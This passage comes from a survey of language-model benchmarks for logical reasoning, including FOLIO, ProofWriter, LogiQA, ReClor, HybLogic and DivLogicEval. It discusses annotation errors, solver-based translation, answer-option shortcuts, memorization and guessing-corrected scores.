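Schoelkopf and colleagues take the gap between the two groups as evidence that the task requires knowledge of first-order logic. The gap may also reflect knowledge of conventions, such as when to answer "unknown" rather than "false". These results are now mainly of historical interest.

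GPT-4 did much better on the WikiLogic stories (75.4%) than on the HybLogic ones (53.1%). One of the HybLogic stories shows why the second kind is hard:

- Employees who are good at time management are efficient.
- Efficient employees perform better than others.
- Those who perform better have more chances of promotion.
- James does not have more chances of promotion.

A reader has to work backwards through three rules to conclude that James is not good at time management. The statement that he exercises every week and is good at time management is therefore false, but GPT-4 answered "unknown".

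Reasoning length may not explain the whole gap. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training data may have included text similar to the WikiLogic stories. RoBERTa, which they trained on FOLIO, did slightly better on HybLogic (63.5%) than on WikiLogic (60.7%), probably because it had learned some of the template patterns.

Two further results suggest that GPT-4's main difficulty was inference rather than reading. Its score hardly changed (64.0%) when it received the formulas instead of the sentences, though errors in the formulas could have cancelled out any benefit from seeing them. People who examined its wrong answers attributed about 65% to a failure to build the chain of reasoning, another 25% to a faulty step, and only 5% to complicated sentences.

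### How to score a translation into logic

FOLIO also tests how well a model translates stories into formulas, and scores the translations on two measures. Syntactic validity is the share of stories in which every formula is well formed. Execution accuracy is the share of conclusions that the inference engine labels correctly using the model's formulas.

GPT-4 wrote formulas with valid syntax about 93% of the time, but its execution accuracy, or how often the formulas led to the right answer, was only 51.7% without worked examples. With examples, it rose to 63.8%.

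Execution accuracy is a rough guide to the quality of a translation. Brunello and colleagues point out that it can be too harsh, because one wrong formula can lower the score as much as a story full of them. It can also be too generous, since the faulty turkey formula above would get full marks. If a model writes WildTurkey in one formula and Turkey in another, the engine cannot connect them and tends to return "unknown", which is the correct label for 27% of the test items.

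The alternative is to compare the model's formula with a reference formula, but two correct formulas may use different vocabulary. MALLS, a set of 28,000 pairs of sentences and formulas generated by GPT-4, comes with a score that is meant to allow for this. The score matches the properties in the two formulas and counts how often the formulas agree across every combination of true and false.

Brunello and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sentence "Every country located in EU is an EU country". One formula might use two properties, Country and InEU, and another a single property, CountryInEU. Both are reasonable, but their results differ for one of the eight combinations of truth values, so the score is 87.5%. The measure also doesn't distinguish "every" from "some", so a formula that uses the wrong one can still get a perfect score.

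Their own solution is to split the task into choosing a vocabulary, meaning the properties, relations and names that the formulas will use, and expressing the sentence in that vocabulary. They test only the second part. The model receives a fixed vocabulary with an explanation of each symbol, and the solver Z3 checks whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to the reference.

On 1,565 premises from FOLIO's training set, OpenAI's o3-mini matched the reference formula 80% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 73%. On 159 textbook exercises with more reliable reference formulas, o3-mini reached 94% and GPT-4o-mini 84%. To check that the models weren't reciting formulas from memory, the researchers asked them to pick the right formula from a list that included up to eight slightly altered copies. On FOLIO, o3-mini picked correctly 95% of the time.

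So these models could usually translate a single sentence when given the vocabulary. To translate a whole story without a fixed vocabulary, a model must also recognize that "gets promoted" and "receives a promotion" are the same property and use one symbol for both throughout. Measuring that ability requires a different test.

### How many of the formulas are wrong

The same research group at the University of Udine later checked FOLIO's formulas by hand. In this audit, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, had two reviewers with training in logic go through 275 entries from the validation set. They found:

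- **Wrong formulas in 42.5% of entries.** About a quarter of these were malformed, with problems such as unmatched brackets. The rest were well formed but had the wrong meaning.
- **Ambiguous sentences in 17.8%.** More than one formula would be defensible, but the dataset accepts only one.
- **Wrong labels in 8.4%.** This is 17 labels, a percentage that fits the 203 conclusions in the validation set and not the 275 entries.

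If a story consistently used an unusual choice, such as treating "school events" as the name of a single thing, the reviewers did not count it as an error. The answers Z3 derived from the original formulas differed from FOLIO's labels 18% of the time. This is surprising because FOLIO's builders had checked the labels with an inference engine.

These errors substantially lowered translation scores. Google's Gemma 4 31B matched 50.9% of the original formulas but 74.2% of the corrected ones, and GPT-4o-mini rose from 48.4% to 61.5%. Part of the gain may come from the vocabularies, which the reviewers also corrected. A low translation score on the original data can therefore reflect errors in the reference formulas rather than in the model's translations.

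The 42.5% error rate may not hold for all of FOLIO. If that many training premises had wrong formulas, o3-mini could have matched 80% of the training formulas only by reproducing many of the mistakes. In their 2025 translation study, Brunello and colleagues estimated an error rate of at least 6% in the training data. The true rate could be higher, because they checked only cases where two models consistently disagreed with the reference formula.

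Language models can reduce the work of checking a similar dataset. When a model flagged suspicious formulas for auditors to review first, they could bring the dataset to 90% accuracy by reviewing fewer than 20% of the entries, compared with more than 76% without the flags.

A solver can also help find errors. In *FoVer*, Pei, Du and Jin (2025) describe a system in which a language model translates a text into code for Z3, which then tests whether the conclusion follows. The researchers checked items where the system's answer differed from the dataset's label and found that the label was sometimes wrong. In one FOLIO item, the conclusion is an "if … then" statement in which both halves are false. Such a statement is true in first-order logic, but the conclusion is labelled false.

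They also found a story whose formulas include Customer(Lily), although the text never says that Lily is a customer. The label follows from the formulas but not from the text. An inference engine would confirm the label, but a model that correctly answered "unknown" from the text would be marked wrong.

FoVer proved or disproved some ProofWriter claims labelled "unknown". Most of these mismatches arise because ProofWriter, by convention, applies rules only forwards, though Pei and colleagues treat them as annotation errors.

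### Handing the inference to a solver

Systems like FoVer can also separate reading errors from inference errors. A wrong answer could come from either when a model answers a question directly. If the model only translates the text into formulas and a solver does the inference, the inference is reliable, and the remaining errors come from the translation or the dataset.

Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, make the same comparison with five recent models, including Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The table shows their averages beside earlier results. Prompts and test items vary between studies, so results are best compared within each row.

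| Benchmark | Model | Model answers from the text | Model translates, solver answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO, WikiLogic stories | GPT-4 | 75.4% | 59.1% | Schoelkopf and colleagues |
| FOLIO, HybLogic stories | GPT-4 | 53.1% | 67.9% | Schoelkopf and colleagues |
| FOLIO | GPT-4o | 72.4% | 70.4% | Pei and colleagues |
| ProofWriter | GPT-4o | 43.5% | 95.5% | Pei and colleagues |
| FOLIO | Average of five models | 80.9% | 77.5% | Canoğlu and Qara |
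| ProofWriter | Average of five models | 87.0% | 97.2% | Canoğlu and Qara |

A solver helps a great deal on ProofWriter, where the sentences are easy to translate into formulas. GPT-4o gains 52 points there, which is good evidence that its errors without the solver were errors of inference. On FOLIO as a whole, the solver brings no gain because translation mistakes cancel out the benefit of perfect inference.

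Using a solver helped GPT-4 on FOLIO's HybLogic stories, which have longer chains of reasoning but simpler sentences. On the WikiLogic stories, translating the sentences for the solver lowered its accuracy, because the sentences are more varied and the chains are shorter. GPT-4's overall scores don't show this difference, since they were almost identical with the solver (63.8%) and without it (64.2%).

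The right-hand column needs one more distinction, because a translation can either fail to run or run and give the wrong answer. With a general prompt, 77.8% of GPT-4o's FOLIO translations ran, and 79.7% of those gave the right answer. With a prompt written for FOLIO, 96.1% ran, but only 73.3% of those were right. The share of all translations that gave the right answer therefore rose from 62.1% to 70.4%, even though the answers the solver returned became less reliable. Neither the overall share nor the accuracy of the translations that ran is enough to show both changes.

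### Checking one step at a time

Canoğlu and Qara's own system avoids translating the whole problem at once. It has three stages:

1. A language model writes a chain of reasoning steps, names the premises that each step uses, and gives an answer.
2. The model translates each step separately, and the prover Prover9 checks whether it follows from the premises named. The system throws away steps that fail.
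3. If the model's answer was true or false, the system keeps it. If the answer was "uncertain", the prover tries to prove or disprove the conclusion from the original premises and the steps that passed.

This system averaged 88.4% on FOLIO, while the best competing system, Logic-LM, scored 83.1%. The researchers used 182 validation items after removing 22 that earlier work had identified as faulty, though the audit suggests that other faulty items remain.

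On FOLIO items whose answer was true or false, the models initially answered "uncertain" 19.7% of the time and very rarely gave the opposite answer. Most of the steps they had written were valid, but they had usually stopped too early, much as GPT-5.4 did on QMFOLBench with its reasoning turned off. The third stage changed 63 FOLIO answers across the five models, and 57 of the changes were correct.

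The third stage's errors usually came from the translation. Across the study's four benchmarks, 41 of the stage's 52 wrong changes came from formulas that contradicted each other. Anything follows from contradictory premises, so the prover could "prove" whatever it tried first. One source of contradictions was reading "either … or" as allowing both. FOLIO's reviewers had written a rule about the distinction between "one or the other" and "one or both".

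### How much room FOLIO has left

*HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent FOLIO scores. On a sample of 200 items, with each model at its highest reasoning setting, GLM-5.3 scored 86.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 85.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 84.5%. The highest and lowest scores differ by three items, far too few to rank the models.

Wrong labels probably account for a good part of the missing 14 to 16 points. If 8.4% of the labels in the sample are wrong, as in the validation set, a perfect reasoner would score about 92%. It would lose a little more on stories that leave out a necessary premise. FOLIO can still show that a model is weak, but with its original labels it is no longer much use for comparing the best models. (Zhang and colleagues describe the audit as showing that corrected labels change accuracy by 11 to 23 points. Those gains were in translation, so they can't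 be added to the 85%.)

In the original study, the human experts matched 95.98% of the labels. Either the test set has fewer wrong labels than the validation set, or the experts made some of the same mistakes as the annotators. The test set isn't public, so outsiders can't check.

### LLMEval-Logic and its separate scores

LLMEval-Logic, a Chinese benchmark from 2026, scores a model's formulas as well as its answers. LLMEval, the Fudan University project behind it, had people write everyday scenarios, such as roommates agreeing on a schedule or a library lending books, before the formulas were produced. This makes finding a good formalization part of the problem, whereas a sentence written from a formula tends to have one obvious translation.

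The basic set has 246 questions, and LLMEval keeps 50 of them private so that models can't train on them. Each question has a reference formalization, supported by two kinds of check. Z3 works out the answer from the formulas, then a rubric of yes-or-no statements written for that question tests whether the formulas keep the conditions in the text, the relations between those conditions and the question itself.

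The rubric can catch errors in the formulas that don't change the solver's answer. Suppose exactly one of two roommates, Ana and Ben, cooks each evening, Ana is away on Monday, and the question is whether Ben must cook on Monday. A model might translate "exactly one" as "at least one", and Z3 would still correctly answer yes. A rubric item checking whether the formulas prevent both from cooking on the same evening would catch the mistake.

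The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 74.0% of the basic questions correctly. On formalization, no model satisfied both Z3 and the rubric on more than about 60% of questions, even when given the reference symbols. Researchers can use the two scores together to look for the source of an error. If a model formalizes a question correctly but answers it wrongly, the fault is probably in the inference. If the formalization contains a wrong rule, the model may have misread the text, or it may have understood the text but been unable to write it in logic, since answering a question doesn't require formulas.

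HyperLogic is a later version of the project in which language models rewrite the human scenarios to make them harder. Two models from different companies then formalize each rewritten scenario independently. A human expert reviews both formalizations with automated help, and Zhang and colleagues release an item only if the corrected formalizations give the same answer.

One of their checks is to remove a formula and see which new situations become possible. If the text allows any of them, the formula was too strict. This would catch the faulty turkey premise, because without that premise Joey could be something other than a turkey, which the story doesn't rule out.

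HyperLogic's basic set has 195 items with about five sub-questions each, and a model must answer every sub-question correctly to get the item right. GPT-5.6 Sol did this on 77.6% of items and GLM-5.3 on 45.6%, so the benchmark separates models that FOLIO can't. Zhang and colleagues also had a language model sort the wrong answers by cause. Misreading a rule accounted for 12% to 26% of each model's errors, while 50% to 64% came from missing possibilities that the rules allow or including ones that they forbid. The models' main weakness on these texts was therefore working through the cases, although the sorting depends on another model's judgement.

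The harder set has 100 items with too many possibilities to work through in text. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score when answering directly, at 15.6%. When it could write and run code, it scored 55.7%. Access to the logic library the benchmark's builders used raised this only to 57.0%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse with the library (20.0%) than without it (26.0%). In one of DeepSeek's failures, the solver gave an exact answer to a problem the model had set up wrongly.

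## Exam questions without logical annotation: LogiQA and ReClor

LogiQA and ReClor take their questions from entrance exams for government jobs and graduate school. Each question has four options and a labeled correct answer, but no logical formulas or proof. The questions cover a much wider range of arguments than ProofWriter or FOLIO, but many don't test deduction.

### Where the questions come from

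LogiQA's questions come from China's National Civil Servants Examination. Liu and colleagues collected 13,918 and kept 8,678 after removing duplicates, questions without exactly four options, and questions that depended on an image, a table or underlined text. Five professional English speakers translated the remaining questions, and three proofreaders sent back translations that weren't good enough. The paragraphs average 77 tokens, and the longest has 323.

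Yu and colleagues gathered ReClor's 6,138 questions from websites and books. About 91% come from actual GMAT (business school) and LSAT (law school) exams, and the rest are practice questions. To stay within fair use, the researchers randomly deleted one wrong option from the original five and shuffled the rest. This raises the chance score from 20% to 25%, so a ReClor score isn't directly comparable with a mark on the real exam.

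A ReClor passage averages 74 words, and its four options average 82 words in total. A model given only the options therefore gets nearly half of the text.

### A LogiQA question about salmon

One LogiQA paragraph describes a river bay. In shortened form, its premises are:

- If there is a dam downstream, salmon can't swim in the bay.
- Salmon swim in the bay only if the trees on the shore are bare.
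- If many sea eagles and brown bears gather there, the salmon have come.
- Many salmon are in the bay now.

The question asks which of these follows: (A) the trees are bare, (B) many eagles and bears are there, (C) there is a dam downstream, or (D) eagles and bears eat salmon.

The answer is A. "Only if" makes bare trees a necessary condition, so the presence of salmon guarantees them. Option B reverses the third premise, since salmon could come without any eagles or bears. Option C contradicts the first premise, because a dam would have kept the salmon out. Option D is true in the real world, but no premise covers what the animals eat.

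This is strict deduction, and each wrong option matches a different mistake. RoBERTa chose the dam, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the model ignoring the "not" in the first premise.

### A ReClor question about headlights

One ReClor passage presents two facts that seem to conflict. Where headlights are optional in good visibility, drivers who always use them have fewer collisions than drivers who use them only when visibility is poor. Yet laws that require headlights at all times don't reduce the total number of collisions. The task is to choose the option that best explains the apparent conflict.

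The right answer is that only very careful drivers turn on their headlights when they don't have to. Careful drivers have fewer collisions anyway, and a law can make everyone else use headlights without making them careful.

This is a good explanation, but the passage doesn't entail it. Another option is that places with such laws often have poor daytime visibility. That might also explain a little, since drivers there would already have had their headlights on much of the time. The task is to choose the option that helps *most*, so a solver has to compare the strength of the explanations and couldn't confirm the answer from formulas of the passage.

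### How much of this is deduction

Yu and colleagues sorted ReClor's 1,000 test questions into 17 types. The table arranges those types by how closely they relate to entailment.

| What the question asks for | ReClor types | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Something that follows from the premises | Implication | 4.6% |
| A premise that the argument needs, or that would make it valid | Necessary assumptions (11.4%), sufficient assumptions (3.0%) | 14.4% |
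| A flaw in an argument, or an argument with the same flaw or structure | Identify a flaw (11.7%), match flaws (3.1%), match the structure (3.0%) | 17.8% |
| Information that supports, undermines or helps to assess an argument | Weaken (11.3%), strengthen (9.4%), evaluation (1.3%) | 22.0% |
| The best explanation or the best-supported claim | Explain or resolve (8.4%), most strongly supported (5.6%) | 14.0% |
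| Other tasks, such as finding the main point or what two speakers disagree about | Six types | 27.2% |

Only the 4.6% of questions in the first row ask directly for an entailment. In one of these, a psychologist says that reading an alphabetic language requires knowing how letters stand for sounds, and that many children taught by the "whole-language" method learn to read. It follows that the method doesn't always prevent children from learning how letters stand for sounds. A tempting wrong option is that the method teaches them this, but they could have learned it elsewhere.

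Questions about assumptions and flaws also require a sense of what follows from what. Counting them as deductive brings the total to 37%, which is a generous estimate. To measure only deduction, researchers could score the implication questions separately, but the test set has just 46 of them, so a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 percentage points.

LogiQA looks more deductive than ReClor. Liu and colleagues labelled its test questions with five types of deductive reasoning from a logic textbook. The percentages for the five types add up to more than 100% because a question can involve several types.

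| Type | Typical wording | Share of questions | RoBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical | "all", "no", "some" | 30.8% | 55.0% |
| Sufficient conditional | "if P, then Q" | 27.6% | 17.1% |
| Necessary conditional | "P only if Q" | 24.7% | 19.3% |
| Conjunctive | "both … and …" | 21.3% | 22.0% |
| Disjunctive | "either … or …" | 18.5% | 22.7% |

A question can belong to one of these types even if its answer doesn't strictly follow. One item defines children's products as those intended for play or use by children aged 12 or under. The correct answer is comic books for ten-year-olds, and milk powder for infants is marked wrong. Ruling out milk powder depends on whether a baby "uses" it, which is a question of word meaning that logic can't settle.

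In another item, everyone who knows Ms. Lin is from Shanghai, and she is David's friend. To conclude that David is from Shanghai, the reader has to assume that people know their friends. FOLIO's reviewers would have written that premise into the story.

These mixtures are why Luo and colleagues classify LogiQA and ReClor as "mixed" reasoning but FOLIO and ProofWriter as deductive. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives another rough estimate of the deductive share, using a larger collection of exam questions. Its benchmark, LogiEval, contains 6,235 questions from the LSAT, the GMAT, the Chinese civil service exam and other tests. Three people checked the reasoning type that a language model proposed for each question, and they labeled 59% deductive. The share could be quite different in ReClor or LogiQA, though, because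 more than half of LogiEval consists of textual entailment questions.

### What the answer letter leaves out

A model that correctly picks A in the salmon question may have applied the "only if" premise, ruled out the other three options, matched some words, or seen the question before.

LogiQA and ReClor don't include formulas or proofs, so researchers can't separate reading errors from inference errors the way they did with FOLIO, or use a solver to find wrong labels. They have to trust the exam writers and, for LogiQA, the translators.

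Wrong answers are a little more informative because exam writers often build options around common mistakes. Even so, RoBERTa's choice of the dam could mean either that it missed a "not" or that it favored words from the passage.

Some researchers later added the missing reasoning to ReClor. MetaLogic (2022) provides graphs of the logical relations between sentences. *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2023) introduces RULE, a dataset of 3,003 multiple-choice subquestions about 943 ReClor questions. Crowdworkers explained why each option is right or wrong, and a language model helped turn their explanations into the subquestions.

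One of the original questions asks what Trisha and Jerod disagree about. Trisha wants families to return to traditional values, and Jerod thinks families are good enough as they are. A subquestion asks why "whether the family is no longer traditional" is the wrong answer. It is wrong because both accept that the family has changed.

Meta's LLaMA 2 70B answered 80.3% of the original questions correctly. It identified the reason for the correct option 90.0% of the time but the reason against a wrong option only 49.4% of the time. People identified these reasons 93.0% and 78.9% of the time, respectively. Kawabata and Sugawara conclude that models can pick the right option without understanding what is wrong with the others.

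The subquestions about wrong options contain awkward negatives, which might account for some of the gap. In a test without the subquestion text, InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, matched explanations to options directly. It was right for 89.7% of correct options and 31.5% of wrong ones, so the wording can't be the main cause.

A more serious weakness of RULE is that its explanations evidently reveal many of the answers. Given five worked examples, InstructGPT scored 70.5% on the subquestions without the passage, and adding the passage didn't improve its score. RULE therefore tests matching reasons to options more than following the argument in a passage.

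### Answering ReClor from the options alone

ReClor's answer options also contain clues to the correct answers. Yu and colleagues measured this with an options-only test, in which a model is given the options without the passage or question. They trained five early language models (GPT, GPT-2, and the smaller versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa) four times each with different random seeds. If the options contained no clues, the models would have scored about 25%. Their average scores ranged from 41.7% to 43.2%.

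Right options are slightly longer than wrong ones, averaging 23.1 tokens compared with 21.8, and an option containing "thereby" is right 56% of the time. Such clues seem too weak or too rare to account for scores of 43%, so the models probably picked up other patterns as well.

Yu and colleagues then used the results to split the 1,000 test questions into an easy set of 440 and a hard set of 560. They counted a question as easy if at least one of the five models got it right in all four runs. A model that guessed at random would get a given question right four times in a row with probability 0.25⁴, or 0.39%, which comes to about four questions per model and at most 20 across the five.

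The 0.39% figure assumes that guesses in the four runs are independent. The runs use the same training data, so they probably share some preferences. A consistent preference unrelated to the right answer would still pick it in every run on about a quarter of the questions. More than 20 of the 440 easy questions may therefore be classed as easy by luck. This doesn't affect the 43% average, which is the stronger evidence that the options contain clues.

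The table compares results with and without the passage. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o scores come from *Thought-Path Contrastive Learning via Premise-Oriented Data Augmentation for Logical Reading Comprehension* (Wang, Jian and Yang, 2024).

| Who answered | What they saw | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, 2020 | Options only | 43.2% | 69.5% | 22.5% |
| RoBERTa-large, 2020 | Everything | 55.6% | 75.5% | 40.0% |
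| Graduate students, 2020 | Everything | 63.0% | 57.1% | 67.2% |
| GPT-3.5, 2024 | Everything | 58.2% | 61.8% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Everything | 89.3% | 90.5% | 88.4% |

RoBERTa-large scored 55.6% on ReClor and 43.2% when given only the answer options, so the passage and question together added only about 12 points. For a model trained on ReClor, the options-only score is a much better baseline than the 25% expected by chance.

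The gap between RoBERTa-large's 75.5% on the easy questions and 40.0% on the hard ones also needs careful interpretation, because the hard set excludes the questions that models reliably answered correctly from the options alone. Shortcuts based on the options therefore tend to fail on the hard set, where RoBERTa-large scored 22.5% without the passage and question, slightly below chance. Adding the full text raised its accuracy by 17.5 points on the hard questions and by 6 on the easy ones. This suggests that the model did use the passage, mostly on questions where the shortcuts failed.

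On ReClor, GPT-3.5 scored only 2.6 points higher than RoBERTa-large overall, but 15 points higher on the hard questions and 14 points lower on the easy ones. GPT-3.5 had only three worked examples and no training on ReClor, so it had less chance to learn the dataset's patterns.

GPT-4o's easy and hard scores differ by only two points. It can't have relied much on the shortcuts that the 2020 models found, or it would have done much worse on the hard set.

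However, a model can exploit ReClor's answer options without training on the dataset. Kawabata and Sugawara found that InstructGPT answered 41.0% of their ReClor questions correctly without the passage or any worked examples. General knowledge probably helps, since some wrong options are implausible whatever the passage says. Anyone who reports a new ReClor score should therefore also run the same model without the passage.

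### Why LogiQA's bias test is weaker evidence

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on LogiQA. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 35.31% to 28.92% when they removed the paragraph, and they concluded that the dataset doesn't have a strong bias. The drop is smaller than RoBERTa-large's on ReClor, but RoBERTa started only ten points above chance on LogiQA, so its accuracy couldn't fall much.

On LogiQA, RoBERTa kept 3.9 of its 10.3 points above chance, or 38%. On ReClor, the base version of RoBERTa kept 71% of its advantage over chance when it saw only the options. LogiQA's options seem to reveal less about the answer, although the two tests differ slightly because the LogiQA model could still read the question.

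A score near chance without the paragraph shows only that this model did not learn a shortcut. RoBERTa was trained on about 7,000 LogiQA questions, and a stronger model might learn patterns that it missed. Shortcuts that help on some questions and hurt on others can also cancel out in the average. Even with the full text, RoBERTa scored 55% on categorical questions but below 25% on the other four types, so something was biasing it towards wrong options. A model that scored highly with the paragraph and close to 25% without it would be convincing evidence of low bias.

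### LogiQA 2.0 and newer scores

The RoBERTa scores are now out of date. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) also released a successor to LogiQA, the *Logiqa2.0 dataset*, which adds new exam questions, improves the translation and has 15,708 multiple-choice questions in total. It includes another version of the task, in which the model decides whether a set of premises supports a single conclusion. The model can't choose an answer by comparing options in this version, but guessing is right half the time.

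On the multiple-choice version of LogiQA 2.0, Wang and colleagues measured 51.2% for GPT-3.5 and 74.8% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's score was 14 points lower than its score on ReClor, perhaps because LogiQA 2.0 demands more deduction, the translation introduces ambiguity, or some official answers are wrong. It is hard to tell which without logical formulas for the questions.

LogiEval reports scores for seven reasoning models from 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. On four-option questions about arguments, the LogiEval format closest to ReClor's, they scored between 81.2% and 89.9%. Six of the seven beat the human average of 85.2%, and this format no longer separates strong models very well.

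The models did worse on questions labeled deductive, scoring between 72.6% and 78.2%. This was the weakest of the four reasoning types for six of the seven models. Scores on syllogisms ranged from 51.9% to 73.5%. Liu, Ding and colleagues describe the lowest of these as near-random on five-option questions, but guessing among five options would give 20%.

LogiEval-Hard is a set of questions chosen because a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, got them wrong. The average accuracy on it is 38%. Choosing questions this way finds hard ones, but it also gathers questions whose official answers are wrong or debatable, because even a good reasoner would be marked wrong on those. The official answers would need rechecking before 38% could be treated as a measure of how badly the models reason.

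GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and current models are far stronger, so ReClor probably has little room left at the top. In 2026, researchers still use these datasets, often for purposes other than ranking the best models:

- Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, took 1,000 questions from each training set to train programs that predict whether a model's answer is right.
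- *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) uses both versions of LogiQA 2.0 to test a way of steering a model's internal activity.
- *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses LogiQA to study the written reasoning of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

### DivLogicEval and deliberately strange premises

Models can often use common sense to answer exam questions. *DivLogicEval* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this while keeping the four-option format and varied language. As in JustLogic, a program fills formulas such as "if A or B, then C" with unrelated everyday sentences. A solver then works out which conclusions follow. Knowing about guitars or senators doesn't help with a premise such as "If a man is tuning a guitar or the museum is closed, then the senator has resigned."

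Every question asks for an option that follows, one that doesn't, or a missing premise. The full set has 12,589 questions, and people checked and edited the 900 test questions.

Chung and colleagues tested how much each benchmark depends on logic by telling GPT-3.5 to answer "without performing any logical reasoning". Its accuracy fell from 32.2% to 28.6% on DivLogicEval, but rose from 57.3% to 59.8% on ReClor and from 51.9% to 53.2% on LogiQA 2.0. These changes are small, and the model may have reasoned despite the instruction. They fit the view that exam questions test skills other than logic, but the options-only results are much better evidence.

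The same study includes a useful check for any multiple-choice benchmark. It rotates the options through all four positions and gives credit only if the model is right every time. Under this rule, GPT-3.5's score dropped from 57.3% to 32.1% on ReClor and from 51.9% to 15.9% on LogiQA 2.0, so many of its correct answers depended on the order of the options.

Because this rule is so strict, Chung and colleagues also propose a score that gives partial credit:

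(c / 4) × (1 + Σ p log₄ p)

Here c is the number of rotations the model gets right, and p is the share of rotations in which it picks a given option. The second factor is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it picks each option once. A model that picks the right option twice and two wrong options once each gets (2/4) × 0.25 = 0.125.

Most models that Chung and colleagues tested scored below 36% on DivLogicEval by ordinary accuracy. The exception was OpenAI's o1-preview at 51.3%, but it answered only 40 questions. Four graduate students, who first took a screening test on symbolic logic, averaged 86.7% on 60 questions. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do much better, given that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got more than 97% right on QMFOLBench.

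Unrelated premises make common sense irrelevant to a problem, while false premises make it conflict with the logic. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) introduces CounterLogic, a set of 1,800 problems designed to separate a conclusion's validity from its agreement with known facts. The problems require one to nine steps.

### Whether models have seen the questions

LogiQA's questions came from an official exam site and many of ReClor's came from open websites, while LogiQA 2.0 is in a public code repository. Because language models are trained on web text, current models have probably seen many of these questions, sometimes with the answers. It is much less clear how much this raises their scores.

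GPT-4o's similar results on easy and hard ReClor questions don't rule out memorization, since a memorized answer would work equally well in both sets. Yu and colleagues shuffled the options, which makes a memorized letter useless, but a model could still recognize the wording of the right option.

The University of Auckland thesis *Developing And Assessing Language Models For Logical Reasoning Over Natural Language* provides some indirect evidence of memorization. It introduces versions of ReClor, LogiQA and LogiQA 2.0 with shuffled options and modified correct answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on these than on the originals. Memorization would produce this drop, but GPT-3.5's trouble with rotated options shows that sensitivity to order could also produce it. The altered questions may also be harder.

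Chung and colleagues used a more direct test on DivLogicEval, checking whether GPT-3.5 could reproduce a question's wrong options word for word. A model can work out the right answer from the passage, but it is unlikely to produce the exact wording of a wrong one unless it was trained on the question. GPT-3.5's output matched only 0.2% of the time. Running this test on ReClor and LogiQA would be far more informative than another accuracy score, because their wrong options have been online for years.

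Researchers also train models on these datasets deliberately. Luo and colleagues included LogiQA in the training data for their LogiGLUE model. Wang and colleagues trained small open models on ReClor and LogiQA 2.0, along with about 18,500 synthetic variations on their questions. Their version of Mistral 7B scored 71.2% on ReClor overall, 78.8% on the easy questions and 65.2% on the hard ones. Training on these datasets is legitimate because the test questions are separate. But the 14-point gap suggests the model also learned some patterns in the options, so its score isn't comparable with that of a model not trained on ReClor.

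### The case for using exam questions

Despite these problems, exam questions have qualities that are hard to get any other way. Specialists write them to distinguish between capable people. They include weak analogies, hidden assumptions and confusions of cause with correlation, which are common in real arguments and absent from ProofWriter. ReClor is a better test of whether a model can criticize an argument than any benchmark of pure deduction.

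The language of these exam questions is also closer to ordinary writing. Chung and colleagues measured how far word frequencies in several test sets diverge from those in Wikipedia, with lower scores meaning a closer match. LogiQA 2.0 scored 1.32 and ReClor 1.44, compared with 2.77 for FOLIO, 4.29 for RuleTaker and 6.24 for PrOntoQA-OOD.

Exams can also supply human scores from real test-takers, as LogiEval's do. Scores that researchers collect themselves depend heavily on whom they recruit and how they count the answers. Three postgraduates averaged 86% on LogiQA. Liu and colleagues also report a "ceiling" of 95%, which counts a question as correct if any of the three got it right. Three people guessing at random would score 58% by that rule.

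ReClor's human scores vary even more. Yu and colleagues' 63.0% comes from ten graduate students who answered ten questions each. Kawabata and Sugawara report 91.5% on their selection of ReClor questions, but they took the majority vote of three crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test on similar questions. GPT-4o's 89.3% is well above the students' score and slightly below the crowdworkers'.

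## How many answers are possible, and what ZebraLogic measures

Random guessing gets about a quarter of the questions right on ReClor or LogiQA. On ZebraLogic's largest puzzles, a random guess has about one chance in 139 quadrillion of being right, because the model has to fill in a whole grid. A correct grid of that size is almost certainly not luck, but some of the drop in accuracy on large grids comes from scoring that requires every cell to be correct.

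### Counting the possible answers

The count depends on what the model has to return.

| What the model returns | Possible answers | Example | Chance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of k labels or options | k | True, false or unknown: 3 | 33.3% |
| One item from each of two lists, with m and n items | m × n | 5 statements and 12 pieces of evidence: 60 | 1.7% |
| Any selection from n facts | 2ⁿ | 10 facts: 1,024 | 0.1% |
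| n things in order | n! | 4 runners in a race: 24 | 4.2% |
| A grid of N houses and M attributes | (N!)^M | 3 houses, 3 attributes: 216 | 0.5% |

These chance scores apply only when each item has one right answer. If a benchmark accepts two of the 60 pairs of statement and evidence, the chance score doubles to 3.3%.

The same puzzle can have very different answer spaces. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) uses zebra puzzles, the type in ZebraLogic, in two short formats. In one, the model judges whether a given person lives in a given house, so guessing is right half the time. In the other, it picks the resident from all the names, so guessing is right 20% of the time with five houses. Neither format requires the full grid, so a model may answer without working out the rest of it.

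### Correcting a score for guessing

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the items and guesses on the rest. If a is its accuracy and c is the chance score, then a = k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives the usual correction for guessing:

k = (a − c) / (1 − c)

An accuracy of 55% means quite different things depending on the number of answers:

| Possible answers | Chance score | Calculation | Corrected score |
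|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | (0.55 − 0.50) / 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 33.3% | (0.55 − 0.333) / 0.667 | 0.33 |
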